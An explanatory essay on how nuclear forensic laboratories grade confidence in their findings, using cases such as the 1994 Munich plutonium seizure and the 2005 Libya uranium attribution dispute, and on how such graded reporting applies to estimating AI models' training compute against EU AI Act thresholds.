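# Graded confidence and reporting language in nuclear attribution, and their use in AI model forensics

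## What nuclear and AI model forensics examine, and the statistics they use

Nuclear forensics is the examination of nuclear and other radioactive material to establish what it is, and how, when and where someone made it. In AI model forensics, a much younger practice with few settled methods, analysts examine a released AI model for traces of how its developer built it, such as how much computation the training took or which earlier model it came from. Certainty is rare in both fields, so analysts grade their confidence in what they report, often with a single word, and people who did none of the measuring have to decide how to act on the findings.

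In June 2009 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence stated that North Korea had "probably" conducted an underground nuclear explosion three weeks before. Suppose an analyst working for a regulator writes that a company "probably" trained its latest model with more computation than the threshold at which a law imposes extra duties. Seismic stations in many countries had recorded the North Korean event, and governments had been monitoring one another's nuclear tests for sixty years. The AI analyst has only a handful of recent methods, no agreed scale of conclusions, and a threshold whose meaning depends on which operations the law counts. A minister who receives both statements cannot tell from the word "probably" alone how likely either claim is or how good the evidence for it is.

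### Nuclear material, debris and signals

Nuclear forensics in its present form dates from the 1990s. Reports of nuclear material outside official control were increasing then, and investigators needed to know where the material had come from, according to *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, a 2015 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Nuclear Forensics*, Mayer and Glaser (2015) call the study of such intact, seized material "predetonation forensics". A laboratory can measure a sample's composition, chemical form, impurities, and grain size and shape.

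Postdetonation forensics is older. The United States used it to confirm the first Soviet nuclear test, held in August 1949, from radioactive samples that aircraft had collected on filters. Debris can reveal a device's type and how sophisticated its design was, but the explosion destroys and scatters much of what a laboratory could have measured. Most debris from an underground test stays below the surface, so monitors rely on seismic waves and on radioactive gases such as xenon. Seismic waves help to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. The gases may not leak out in detectable amounts.

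Much of the laboratory work concerns isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, so a sample with a much higher share must have gone through enrichment. A signature is a property, or combination of properties, that is characteristic of a material. Specialists can interpret some signatures without outside information. For example, radioactive elements decay at known rates, so the amount of decay products in a sample gives the time since someone last purified it. Other signatures mean little without a reference set, a collection of known materials for comparison. The impurities in natural uranium can point to a type of ore, but only if the laboratory knows which impurities various ores contain. Mayer and Glaser stress that a laboratory can measure such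 properties very precisely and still be quite unsure about the material's history. Naming the people responsible is a further step, called attribution, which also draws on police work and intelligence.

### Weights, training compute and legal thresholds

A modern AI model is a neural network, and AI model forensics studies its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the network trillions of fragments of text (or images, or sound), measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Some developers publish the finished weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the outputs, which leaves an outside analyst with much less to examine.

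Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission (2025), the executive of the European Union, gives several examples in its guidelines for developers. One is a language model with 3.8 billion weights, small by current standards, that took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A total of 10^25 FLOP is more than a hundred times as large. Under the Commission's assumptions for the H100, a common AI chip, 10,000 chips running at half their peak speed would reach that total in a little over three weeks.

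The total also depends on what is counted. For its highest threshold, the Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, even though the 90 discarded examples never affect the weights. Computation spent on testing the model does not count. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights, the computation that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total, but if the developer trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation, the training of the parent model does not count. An analyst may therefore need to know where a model came from before saying whether it exceeds the threshold.

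*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for regulating AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models may pose greater risks. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a high threshold mostly affects companies with a great deal of money. The study acknowledges that the link between computation and capability is weakening, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation and some recent models do much of their work after training, while they answer a question. It also discusses an objection from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the thresholds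 in use lack a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues defend a threshold only as a way to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and say regulators need other means to catch the rest.

The most important threshold for what follows is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows that that year's amendments left the figure unchanged. The Commission must adjust the figure when technology makes this necessary. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the present threshold catches too many older models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that,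 as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

A provider (the company that puts the model on the market) is allowed to cross the threshold, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also place a model in the category that falls below the threshold.

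Proposals for international agreements on AI rely on similar limits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer that wants to prove it has trained no model above some FLOP threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which a verifier would check a developer's account of its training code, data and intermediate weights, partly by seeing whether the model improved during training as such models normally do.

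For now, developers report their own training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups complained to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declaration, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute. A provider might understate its training compute or fail to declare a model. Records from cloud companies would be a more direct check, but Erben and colleagues note that around three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators have little legal reach. The main reason to examine a released model is that anyone can obtain its published weights without the developer's cooperation. One spot check that Erben and colleagues suggest is to estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests.

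The answer can now affect enforcement by the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The statistical terms

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a claim is to be true. If an analyst judges well and assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred claims, about seventy will turn out to be true and about thirty false. The false claims do not mean that the analyst made thirty mistakes.

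An *uncertainty interval* is a range of plausible values for a quantity. In August 1994 police at Munich airport arrested a passenger from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium in his suitcase. Mayer and Glaser report that its decay products date its production to the end of 1979, with an uncertainty of about half a year, which gives an interval from roughly mid-1979 to mid-1980. An interval should come with the probability that it contains the true value, since a range that is right two times in three is much weaker than one that is right nineteen times in twenty. Intervals are particularly troublesome near a legal threshold because they can include values on both sides of it. The Commission expects a developer's compute estimate to be accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the figure is below the threshold, but the interval runs from 6.3 × 10^24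 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the true value may well be above the threshold.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Suppose that a certain pattern of impurities appears in 80 percent of uranium samples from sandstone deposits and in 2 percent of samples from all other deposits (the figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so the pattern is 40 times as probable if the uranium came from sandstone as if it did not. The odds that the uranium came from sandstone also depend on how common sandstone uranium is among the material the sample could have come from, so they are not necessarily 40 to 1.

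This last quantity is the *base rate*, which is how common the property is before anyone runs the test. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the property that the test flags anyway. An imaginary test looks for models that exceeded 10^25 FLOP although their developers declared less. It flags 90 percent of the models with this property and has a false positive rate of 5 percent. A regulator applies it to two groups of 1,000 models. The first group is every model on a public website, and 20 of them have the property. The second group is models from companies already under suspicion because of other evidence, and 500 of them have the property.

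| | All models on the site | Models already under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 50% |
| Correct flags | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| False flags | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 95% |

Both columns use the same test, with the same likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so they go from 20:980 to 18:49 in the first group and from 1:1 to 18:1 in the second.

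A laboratory can estimate the likelihood ratio by running its test on known cases. The base rate has to come from elsewhere, and often nobody has a good figure for it. Mayer and Glaser counted only about sixty cases with a comprehensive nuclear forensic investigation when they wrote, too few to show much about how often smuggled material comes from any given source.

### Two ways to misread a graded finding

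A flag raises the probability that a company is guilty from 2 percent to the 27 percent shown in the table, which is ample reason to ask the company for its records. Officials could misread this graded finding in two ways. They might treat it as proof and open proceedings against every company on the list, in which case nearly three in four of the accused would be innocent. Or they might notice that most flags are false, conclude that the analysts know nothing, and ignore the list.

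Both errors are also possible in nuclear cases. In May 1999, customs officers at the Turkish-Bulgarian border found 10 grams of highly enriched uranium in the boot of a car. A nine-month analysis showed that the material was reprocessed uranium from spent fuel, with an original uranium-235 content of 90 percent. Mayer and Glaser report that investigators still could not establish where it originally came from or where its lawful owners lost control of it. Someone who expected the laboratory to name a culprit would call this a failure and disregard firm knowledge about how the material was made. Mayer and Glaser consider expectations of nuclear forensics often unrealistic, but they say a thorough examination always yields useful hints about a material's history.

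Both mistakes become more tempting when a decision cannot wait. According to *Nuclear Forensics*, a joint report by the American Physical Society and AAAS, political leaders would face days to months of uncertainty after a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, while results came in piece by piece. The societies proposed a standing panel of scientists and senior officials, modeled on one that advised the US government on foreign nuclear tests during the Cold War. The panel would tell decision makers what was known, how confidently, and what was still unknown.

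## From measurement to attribution, and who takes each step

Before a minister hears that smuggled uranium came from a particular country, several people have usually worked on the claim. A chemist measured the sample, a specialist compared the results with records of known materials, and an intelligence analyst added information from informants or intercepted messages. Each used different evidence and could have made a different kind of mistake.

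### From the sample to a finding

Mayer and Glaser give two examples of what a laboratory can state. The first is that the uranium in a sample contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. This is characterization, which describes the sample from measurements made on it. The second is that the impurities are "consistent with natural uranium mined from sandstone deposits". This requires interpretation, which means comparing the measurements with known ores, and it still leaves every sandstone deposit in the world as a possible source. Naming the mine and the person who stole the uranium would go much further, into attribution.

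Characterization starts with the naked eye, since the IAEA notes that the exact dimensions of a fresh fuel pellet are often unique to one manufacturer. Instrumental analyses follow, roughly from fastest to slowest. *Documentation of a Model Action Plan to Deter Illicit Nuclear Trafficking* (Smith, Kristo and colleagues, 2006) schedules gamma spectroscopy, which identifies isotopes by the radiation they emit, within a day. Mass spectrometry, which separates isotopes by weight and is much more precise, takes up to a week, and the slowest chemical work takes up to two months.

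Analysts start comparing materials before they finish measuring. The IAEA describes a loop in which analysts use each comparison to rule materials in or out and to choose what to measure next. One signature is seldom enough to identify a material, but several together can be. Suppose three plants, A, B and C, make uranium fuel. A seized pellet's enrichment fits plants A and B, and its diameter fits plants B and C. Together, the two measurements leave only B, provided that no fourth plant makes the same pellet.

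Reasoning by exclusion depends heavily on that proviso. One clear mismatch can remove a candidate from the list, but even many matches may not rule out a source that nobody has sampled. To exclude a source, the analyst must also know how much its material varies. If plant A sometimes makes pellets with a different enrichment, a mismatch proves little. Mayer and Glaser report that nuclear forensic analysts often narrow a list of possible facilities by exclusion, step by step, and that a direct one-to-one match, as with fingerprints, is unusual.

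Some signatures, such as the age of a material, can be interpreted without a reference set. Mayer and Glaser call these "predictive" and the rest "comparative". Reference sets are hard to build because the data are sensitive. Countries keep their own libraries of nuclear material, and the IAEA warns that a laboratory is unlikely to get access to another state's classified documents. A national library is therefore most useful for determining whether a sample came from the country's own stocks, and may be of little help in tracing a sample that came from elsewhere.

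The IAEA says findings typically address what type of material it is, where it might have originated and how it was probably made. Its list does not include who was responsible. The IAEA wants even a preliminary summary to state the main assumptions, the confidence in each finding (laboratories have scales for this) and any alternative explanations that remain credible. A final report should also identify any conflicting data and explain why the analysts discounted it.

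### Who does what in the United States

According to the US National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), one group analyses the material and a separate group names a culprit. The Attribution Assessment Group receives the technical results and weighs them with information from intelligence and law enforcement.

| Step | Main US bodies |
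|---|---|
| Collecting samples and signals | Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), FBI, National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an Army unit for nuclear, chemical and biological hazards |
| Characterization and interpretation | Energy Department laboratories, AFTAC and the laboratories that support it |
| Using technical results in intelligence work | Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee |
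| Attribution | Attribution Assessment Group |
| Deciding what to do | President and national security officials |

The four bodies that collect evidence practise together. ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon, NNSA and FBI do presidential nuclear exercise* (2025) describes a January 2025 exercise around Schenectady, New York, in which they rehearsed gathering evidence after a nuclear attack. The FBI also does ordinary forensic work, such as fingerprinting, and runs the criminal investigation. The National Academies call the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a committee of the intelligence agencies, the "standing customer" for the technical results.

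The Department of Homeland Security used to coordinate this work, but the National Academies found that its leaders had effectively given up that responsibility in favour of other missions. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 transferred several of Homeland Security's roles to the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order approved in August 2026, makes the department and the NNSA responsible for operational nuclear forensics.

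### The Munich plutonium

The plutonium that police seized in a suitcase at Munich airport in 1994 shows how much the laboratory steps can establish. Mayer and Glaser report that the suitcase also held 122 grams of uranium and 210 grams of lithium metal enriched in an isotope used in thermonuclear weapons. About 87 percent of the plutonium was plutonium-239, which made it close to weapon-grade. Under the microscope, its particles had several shapes, a sign that they came from more than one production process.

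The analysts then compared the seized powder with samples from a German plant that made fuel from plutonium and uranium. The German samples had much coarser grains, so the powder came from a different process. Its mix of plutonium isotopes was consistent with the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design, and clearly ruled out the light-water reactors common in the West. Mayer and Glaser say that ruling these out reinforced the belief that the plutonium was Russian. The passenger's flight from Moscow also suggested a Russian origin, but that was police evidence, and a courier can fly from one country with material produced in another.

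Russian experts did their own analysis but never published it. The case involved people in Germany, Russia and Spain, and investigators never fully established what had happened. The German foreign intelligence service's controversial role became the subject of a two-year government inquiry. The laboratory work was detailed and successful, but it had almost no bearing on those questions, because measurements such as the size of a plutonium grain cannot show who arranged a sale.

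### The Bulgarian uranium and two later seizures

*Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (Smith, 2021) gives a fuller account than Mayer and Glaser's of the highly enriched uranium that Bulgarian officers found in a car in May 1999. Smith puts the amount at 4 grams instead of their 10, and the place at Ruse, on the Danube, far from the Turkish border. The driver had tried and failed to sell the material in Turkey and was heading back north. Mayer and Glaser's list of incidents also gives Ruse, so Smith is probably right about the place.

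The uranium was a fine black powder in a glass ampoule, set in yellow wax inside a lead cylinder. About 12 percent of the uranium was uranium-236, an isotope that builds up when uranium spends time in a reactor. This isotope, together with traces of plutonium and radioactive caesium, identified the material as reprocessed fuel. Decay products dated its last purification to October 1993, give or take 50 days.

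Some of the best clues to the uranium's origin came from its packaging. The wax got its colour from barium chromate, which is not common in North America, and the car contained a shipping document in Cyrillic script. Smith concludes that the uranium came from an industrial plant outside North America, probably in the former Soviet Union. A court convicted the driver only of a customs offence, because Bulgaria then had no law against possessing nuclear material without permission.

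Police in Paris and in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, later seized powder in strikingly similar packaging.

| | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 | Chisinau, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purified | October 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) | December 1992 (± 1 year) |

Such an unusual mix of isotopes is unlikely to turn up three times by chance, and investigators concluded that the three samples had a similar origin. However, the purification dates of the Ruse and Paris samples are about thirteen months apart, far more than their stated uncertainties allow. Smith says this may reflect different production batches. Analysts could thus link three smuggling cases across twelve years, but they could not name the plant or tell whether the uranium had been taken in one theft or several.

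### The Libyan uranium

A dispute over uranium from Libya in 2005 had much larger diplomatic consequences. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and surrendered nearly two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound enrichment plants process. In August 2004 the IAEA still considered the origin of the hexafluoride Libya had received in 2000 and 2001 an open question. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the agency had "uncorroborated information" but no "proof" that North Korea might have supplied Libya.

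On 2 February 2005 the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that US experts had traced the material to North Korea. *NAPSNet Daily Report Wednesday, February 02, 2005* (Nautilus Institute, 2005) summarises both stories. The Times quoted an official who was certain to "90 percent or better" that the material was North Korean. *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (Lewis, 2005) pointed out the same month that the two newspapers described quite different science.

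In the Times account, the experts measured the isotopes in the uranium itself, apparently including the rare uranium-234, and compared them with samples from other countries. They had no North Korean sample, so they reached North Korea by ruling out Pakistan and other suspects. In the Post account, an Energy Department group found traces of plutonium on the containers and matched them to Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. The group reasoned that North Korea would probably have made much of its hexafluoride there too. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the plutonium traces came from Yongbyon and, separately, that analysts had concluded North Korea was the "likely" supplier.

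A hypothetical example shows how much elimination could contribute. Before the test, an analyst assigns a probability of 60 percent to the sources in the collection combined, 30 percent to North Korea, and 10 percent to some other unsampled source. The uranium then matches nothing in the collection. If the test always detects a sampled source, the 60 percent falls to zero and North Korea's probability rises to 30/40, or 75 percent. If the test misses a sampled source one time in ten, 6 of the 60 points remain and North Korea's probability is 30/46, or about 65 percent. To reach 90 percent, the analyst would need further reasons to think another unsampled source unlikely.

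Wolfsthal raised both problems at the time in *Not So Fast* (2005). The uranium could have come from a mine missing from the US collection. It could also have come from a mine in the collection, because the share of uranium-234 can vary greatly within one mine and even within one sample of ore. Even if the ore was North Korean, another country might have converted it to hexafluoride. Pakistan had large conversion plants, while nobody outside North Korea knew for certain that the country could make the compound.

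Wolfsthal thought the plutonium suggested some link with North Korea, possibly through an intermediary such as Pakistan. But the containers could have picked up the traces from other equipment, or passed through North Korea on their way from somewhere else. The two lines of evidence support each other to some extent, since a coincidence would have to explain both, but neither identifies the buyer.

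The Bush administration nevertheless told other governments that North Korea had exported nuclear material to Libya. In late January and early February 2005, two National Security Council officials, Michael Green and William Tobey, briefed China, South Korea and Japan. Green also carried a letter from President Bush to President Hu Jintao. *U.S. Asks China to Increase Pressure on North Korea* (Sanger and Broad, 2005) connects the letter to the new evidence.

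In March the Washington Post reported a different version, which Fox News' *U.S. Misled Allies on Nuclear Exports* recounts. According to two US officials, the intelligence showed that North Korea had supplied the hexafluoride to Pakistan, and that Pakistan had sold it to Libya. They said the government had no evidence that North Korea knew of the second sale. The forensic results fit this version just as well, because the uranium would have the same isotopes whichever route it took. Excluding Pakistan as the uranium's origin does not exclude a Pakistani seller.

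A senior administration official replied that the allies had received an accurate account and that the briefings had made clear the sale went through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The briefing paper mentioned Pakistan only once, in a passage that stressed North Korea's guilt. *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?* (Lewis, 2005) quotes a South Korean official who called the Post story "70% correct" and said Green had disclosed Pakistan's involvement but exaggerated North Korea's. Lewis adds that the IAEA had tried to reproduce the American results and found the evidence inconclusive.

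Later that month, Sanger and Broad (2005) reported in *Using Clues From Libya To Study a Nuclear Mystery* that Libya had handed over financial ledgers, and that US officials believed one large payment had gone to North Korea. No isotope measurement could have supplied this evidence about a transaction. A European diplomat quoted in *Libya link to North Korean uranium is still uncertain* saw a growing number of clues that the uranium was North Korean, but called the exact connection "a mystery".

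By then the claim had done some damage. Soon after the first press reports, North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons and would not return to the six-nation talks about its programme. Charles Pritchard, a former US envoy to those talks, told the Post that this reaction was "absolutely linked" to the briefings. US officials and foreign diplomats said allies became more doubtful as they learned what the briefings had left out.

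### Can the steps be kept apart?

The Libyan case seems to be a strong reason to state each step separately. However, the steps are less distinct in practice than in theory, and Mayer and Glaser call the boundary between forensics and attribution "blurry". They first define forensics as measurement alone, but then include findings about types of ore, which depend on comparison and judgement. The IAEA expects nuclear forensics to help establish what a material was intended for, which is partly a question about people. Smith and colleagues define attribution as combining forensic, police and intelligence information, yet their action plan says that once a laboratory has interpreted its data, "attribution of the origin of the material is possible".

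Decision makers also want to know who was responsible. The National Academies quote a scenario in which a nuclear bomb has just destroyed the centre of an American city, and within minutes the president asks who did it, whether they had help and whether there are more bombs. These questions cannot be answered from a list of isotopes. The government also has a reason to sound confident before any attack, because it hopes to deter a secret one by convincing potential attackers that it would identify them. But the National Academies also warn that forensics may be needed to prevent retaliation against the wrong country, which is a reason to be careful about naming a culprit.

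None of this requires the separate statements to disappear once someone has combined them. An official can give the president a name and, on the same page, the steps that led to it. In the Libyan case, such a briefing might have read roughly as follows (the wording is invented, the content comes from the press reports):

- The uranium matches none of our samples from other countries. We have no sample from North Korea.
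- The containers carry traces of plutonium like those from Yongbyon. The traces may have come from other equipment.
- We think it likely that the uranium came from North Korea.
- Intelligence indicates that North Korea supplied it to Pakistan, which sold it to Libya. We have no evidence that North Korea knew of the second sale.

The weakest step here is from the uranium's origin to a knowing sale. Suppose the official quoted in the Times was right to put the probability of a North Korean origin at 90 percent. Suppose also that, if the uranium was North Korean, there was an even chance (an invented figure) that North Korea had knowingly sold it to Libya. The claim that the allies heard would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Further tests on the uranium could raise only the first probability. To learn whether North Korea had knowingly sold it to Libya, the US government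 would have needed to ask Pakistan.

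## Conclusion scales used by nuclear forensic laboratories

Nuclear forensic laboratories usually grade the strength of their evidence, with words such as "conclusive", "suggestive" and "inconclusive". An official who calls North Korea the "likely" source of some uranium is instead grading how probable a claim is. The laboratories' terms can be hard to apply. In a 2010 exercise, one laboratory reached two different answers from the same samples, depending on how it combined the measurements.

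### What confidence rests on

The IAEA separates confidence in a measurement from confidence in its interpretation. To be confident in a measurement, a laboratory should use a validated method, one that suits the material and can measure what the analysts are looking for. It should check its results against certified reference materials, whose composition is already known, and its staff should have shown that they can do the work. A laboratory can meet all these conditions before a case begins.

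Confidence in an interpretation depends heavily on the case. Analysts should state the uncertainty in each measurement and each comparison with known materials, along with the alternative explanations they considered. Confidence rises when several results support the same conclusion. Investigators must also document who held the sample at every stage, because even a perfect measurement is of little use in court if nobody can show that the sample measured is the one the police seized.

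Officials will ask for findings long before the analysis is complete. For a seized fuel pellet, a preliminary report with the elements that the IAEA asks for might look like this (the content is invented):

- **Finding:** The pellet is uranium oxide with about 1 percent uranium-235.
- **Confidence:** High for the material, moderate for the enrichment.
- **Assumption:** The uranium is evenly mixed throughout the pellet.
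- **Alternatives:** Either of two known plants could have made it, or a plant missing from our records.

The assumption was false for one of two pellets in a 2017 exercise. It is easy to leave out because it seems harmless.

Laboratories typically report after 24 hours, one week and two months, as results come in from the faster and then the slower analyses. A confidence level may fall from one report to the next, because a new measurement can lead analysts to reconsider an explanation they had set aside. The IAEA says laboratories should ideally have a method for expressing how confident they are in the findings of early reports, but its guide does not provide a scale.

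### The Graded Decision Framework

The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG), an informal association of scientists, police and regulators founded in 1996, runs Collaborative Materials Exercises. The organisers invent a smuggling case, send matching samples to laboratories around the world and compare the laboratories' reports. The ITWG developed a guideline for these reports called the Graded Decision Framework.

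Kristo, Bibby and colleagues (2010) describe in *Final Report* how their laboratory, Lawrence Livermore in California, applied the ITWG's provisional guideline on graded comparison in the third exercise. The guideline was an early version of the framework. The later version may differ in detail, but the published results of the fifth exercise use much the same words.

In the 2010 scenario, police in the fictional country of Texmex seized two small pieces of highly enriched uranium. The first question was whether each piece fell under a law against moving more than 1 gram of uranium enriched above 1 percent. A measured value counted as over the limit only if it exceeded the limit by more than the measurement's uncertainty. Both pieces weighed more than 5 grams and contained over 91 percent uranium-235, so the answer was "conclusive positive above".

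The second question, whether the two pieces were similar, was much harder. The analysts compared 46 characteristics and graded each on a five-level scale. For numerical characteristics, they divided the difference between the pieces by the measurement uncertainty. In their results, ratios of up to 0.4 were graded "conclusive similar", ratios of 0.5 to 2.5 "suggestive similar", and ratios of 3.5 or more "conclusive dissimilar".

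| Grade | Characteristics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive dissimilar | 22 | Uranium-235 content, mass |
| Suggestive dissimilar | 0 | |
| Inconclusive | 0 | |
| Suggestive similar | 10 | Length, iron impurity |
| Conclusive similar | 14 | Shape, a number written on both pieces |

The overall result was "inconclusive" because strong evidence of difference and strong evidence of similarity cancelled each other out. None of the 46 characteristics had itself been graded "inconclusive".

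Kristo and colleagues explain that the answer depends on what "similar" means. If investigators want to know whether the uranium came from the same source, isotopes and age should count for more than shape. If they want to know whether someone processed the two pieces in the same way, the structure of the metal and its impurities should count for more. The guideline allowed such weighting, but the tally did not use it. A colleague then compared three groups of measurements statistically, leaving out characteristics such as shape, and found no similarity. The laboratory concluded that the two pieces came from different source materials. But the organic compounds on their surfaces were strongly correlated, which suggests that the pieces had spent time in similar surroundings and could have passed through the same smuggler.

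The grades for single characteristics are also less reliable than they appear. One dating method gave ages of 3.7 years (± 2.6) and 3.0 years (± 1.6). The difference was small compared with the uncertainty, so the ages counted as "conclusive similar", although the true ages could easily have been years apart. A more precise method gave 6.86 and 6.04 years, each with an uncertainty of about two weeks, and these ages counted as "conclusive dissimilar". Under this rule, laboratories with less precise instruments will find more conclusive similarities. A difference in mass also counted as conclusive, although two pieces cut from the same block can easily differ in mass.

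### Two pellets with the same enrichment

Isotopes are usually the best way to tell two uranium samples apart, but the organisers of the fifth exercise, completed in 2017, deliberately made them nearly useless. *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* (Taylor, Higginson et al., 2020) describes the case and the results. In the scenario, a radiation alarm at a steel mill led police to a fuel pellet in a load of scrap metal, and six months later border guards found another in a parcel van. The two drivers were brothers. Laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation had to say whether the pellets were related and which of two plants might have made them.

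France's atomic energy commission had manufactured both pellets for the exercise in 2014. For each pellet, it mixed the same two uranium oxide powders, one enriched to 4.5 percent uranium-235 and the other depleted to 0.3 percent, to reach about 1 percent. It pressed both batches twice. For pellet A, it used a higher pressure the second time, as in ordinary production of reactor fuel. For pellet B, it used a lower pressure the second time, a method from experiments in the late 1970s. The uranium in pellet B was also much less evenly mixed.

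The laboratories used more than 30 techniques. The published results group the main ones by how well they could tell the pellets apart.

| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Isotope measurements on the bulk material |
| Suggestive | Electron microscope images; trace elements in the bulk material |
| Conclusive | Isotopes in single particles; autoradiography (an image of where the radioactivity is); diffraction under an electron microscope; hardness of single grains |

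A bulk measurement dissolves a piece of the pellet and averages everything in it, so both pellets came out at about 1 percent. Their ages did not distinguish them either, as the results from the eleven laboratories that dated them fitted the production of the powders in March 2012. The trace elements differed slightly but consistently, with pellet A containing a little more iron, chromium and nickel, probably from the sieving, grinding and pressing equipment.

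Particle analysis gave the clearest answer. Six laboratories collected tiny particles from each pellet and measured them one at a time with secondary ion mass spectrometry, which uses a beam of ions to knock atoms off the surface. According to one laboratory, the particles from pellet A averaged 1 percent uranium-235. In pellet B, about 90 percent of the particles contained 0.3 percent and the other 10 percent contained 4.5 percent. No bulk measurement could have recovered the two ingredients so directly. (These shares would average only 0.72 percent, but a count of particles need not match their proportions by weight. By weight, enriched powder must make up about a sixth of the pellet.)

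The same laboratory found "no indication of blending" in pellet A. This correctly described the measurements, but pellet A was a blend of the same two powders, only better mixed. The laboratory would have been wrong if it had written that pellet A was not a blend.

The "conclusive" grade for the hardness of individual grains seems too strong. Only one laboratory measured it, and its ranges for pellet A (6.24 ± 0.32 gigapascals) and pellet B (5.79 ± 0.34 gigapascals) overlap. Under the cut-offs in the 2010 Livermore results, the difference would have counted as suggestive evidence that the pellets were similar. The other methods graded conclusive are better supported, especially particle analysis, where several laboratories agreed with one another and with the known history of the pellets.

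The uranium in the pellets had a common origin, and only the manufacture differed. The report would need a separate grade for each of these claims, because a police officer who heard only that the pellets were "conclusively dissimilar" might dismiss the link between the brothers.

### The sixth and eighth exercises

In the sixth exercise, the laboratories also had a mock library of declared materials to compare with their samples. *Celestial Skónis* (Schwantes, 2022) reports that 22 laboratories took part, working with 15 law enforcement agencies. In the scenario, someone had found depleted uranium metal at a recycling plant, and the trail led to a foundry and a storage locker. Some objects carried traces of two powders, one of depleted uranium and one of weapons-grade plutonium (*Exercise Celestial Skónis*, 2022).

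The precision a laboratory needed depended on the claim. After one week, gamma spectroscopy still gave better values than mass spectrometry for several isotopes, but by the two-month report mass spectrometry was better for most. Schwantes notes that laboratories did not need this extra precision to conclude that two of the samples were linked, but did need it to confirm "with high confidence" that both were consistent with the library. A laboratory could therefore have given the link a high grade early and kept the library match at a lower grade until the final report. A few laboratories also used particle analysis to separate the two powders, which a bulk measurement would have mixed together.

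The eighth exercise ended in May 2026 and was the largest so far. It involved 27 laboratories from 26 countries and the European Commission, together with 17 law enforcement agencies, according to the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helps to run the series (PNNL, 2026). Participants examined four materials containing uranium from two fictional crime scenes. They could also examine fingerprints, torn rubbish bags and chinchilla hair.

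Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026) gives an example of the resulting language. The laboratory found uranium silicide in aluminium with traces of titanium, and called this "consistent with specific types of nuclear fuel". The phrase is accurate, but an investigator cannot learn from it how many other materials would fit equally well. Neither PNNL's nor Los Alamos's account gives the grades that participants assigned or how often they were right.

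### Scales based on likelihood ratios

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, an association of police and government laboratories, published a guideline on evaluative reporting in 2015. Analysts following it compare at least two explanations and express the resulting likelihood ratio in words.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
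| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

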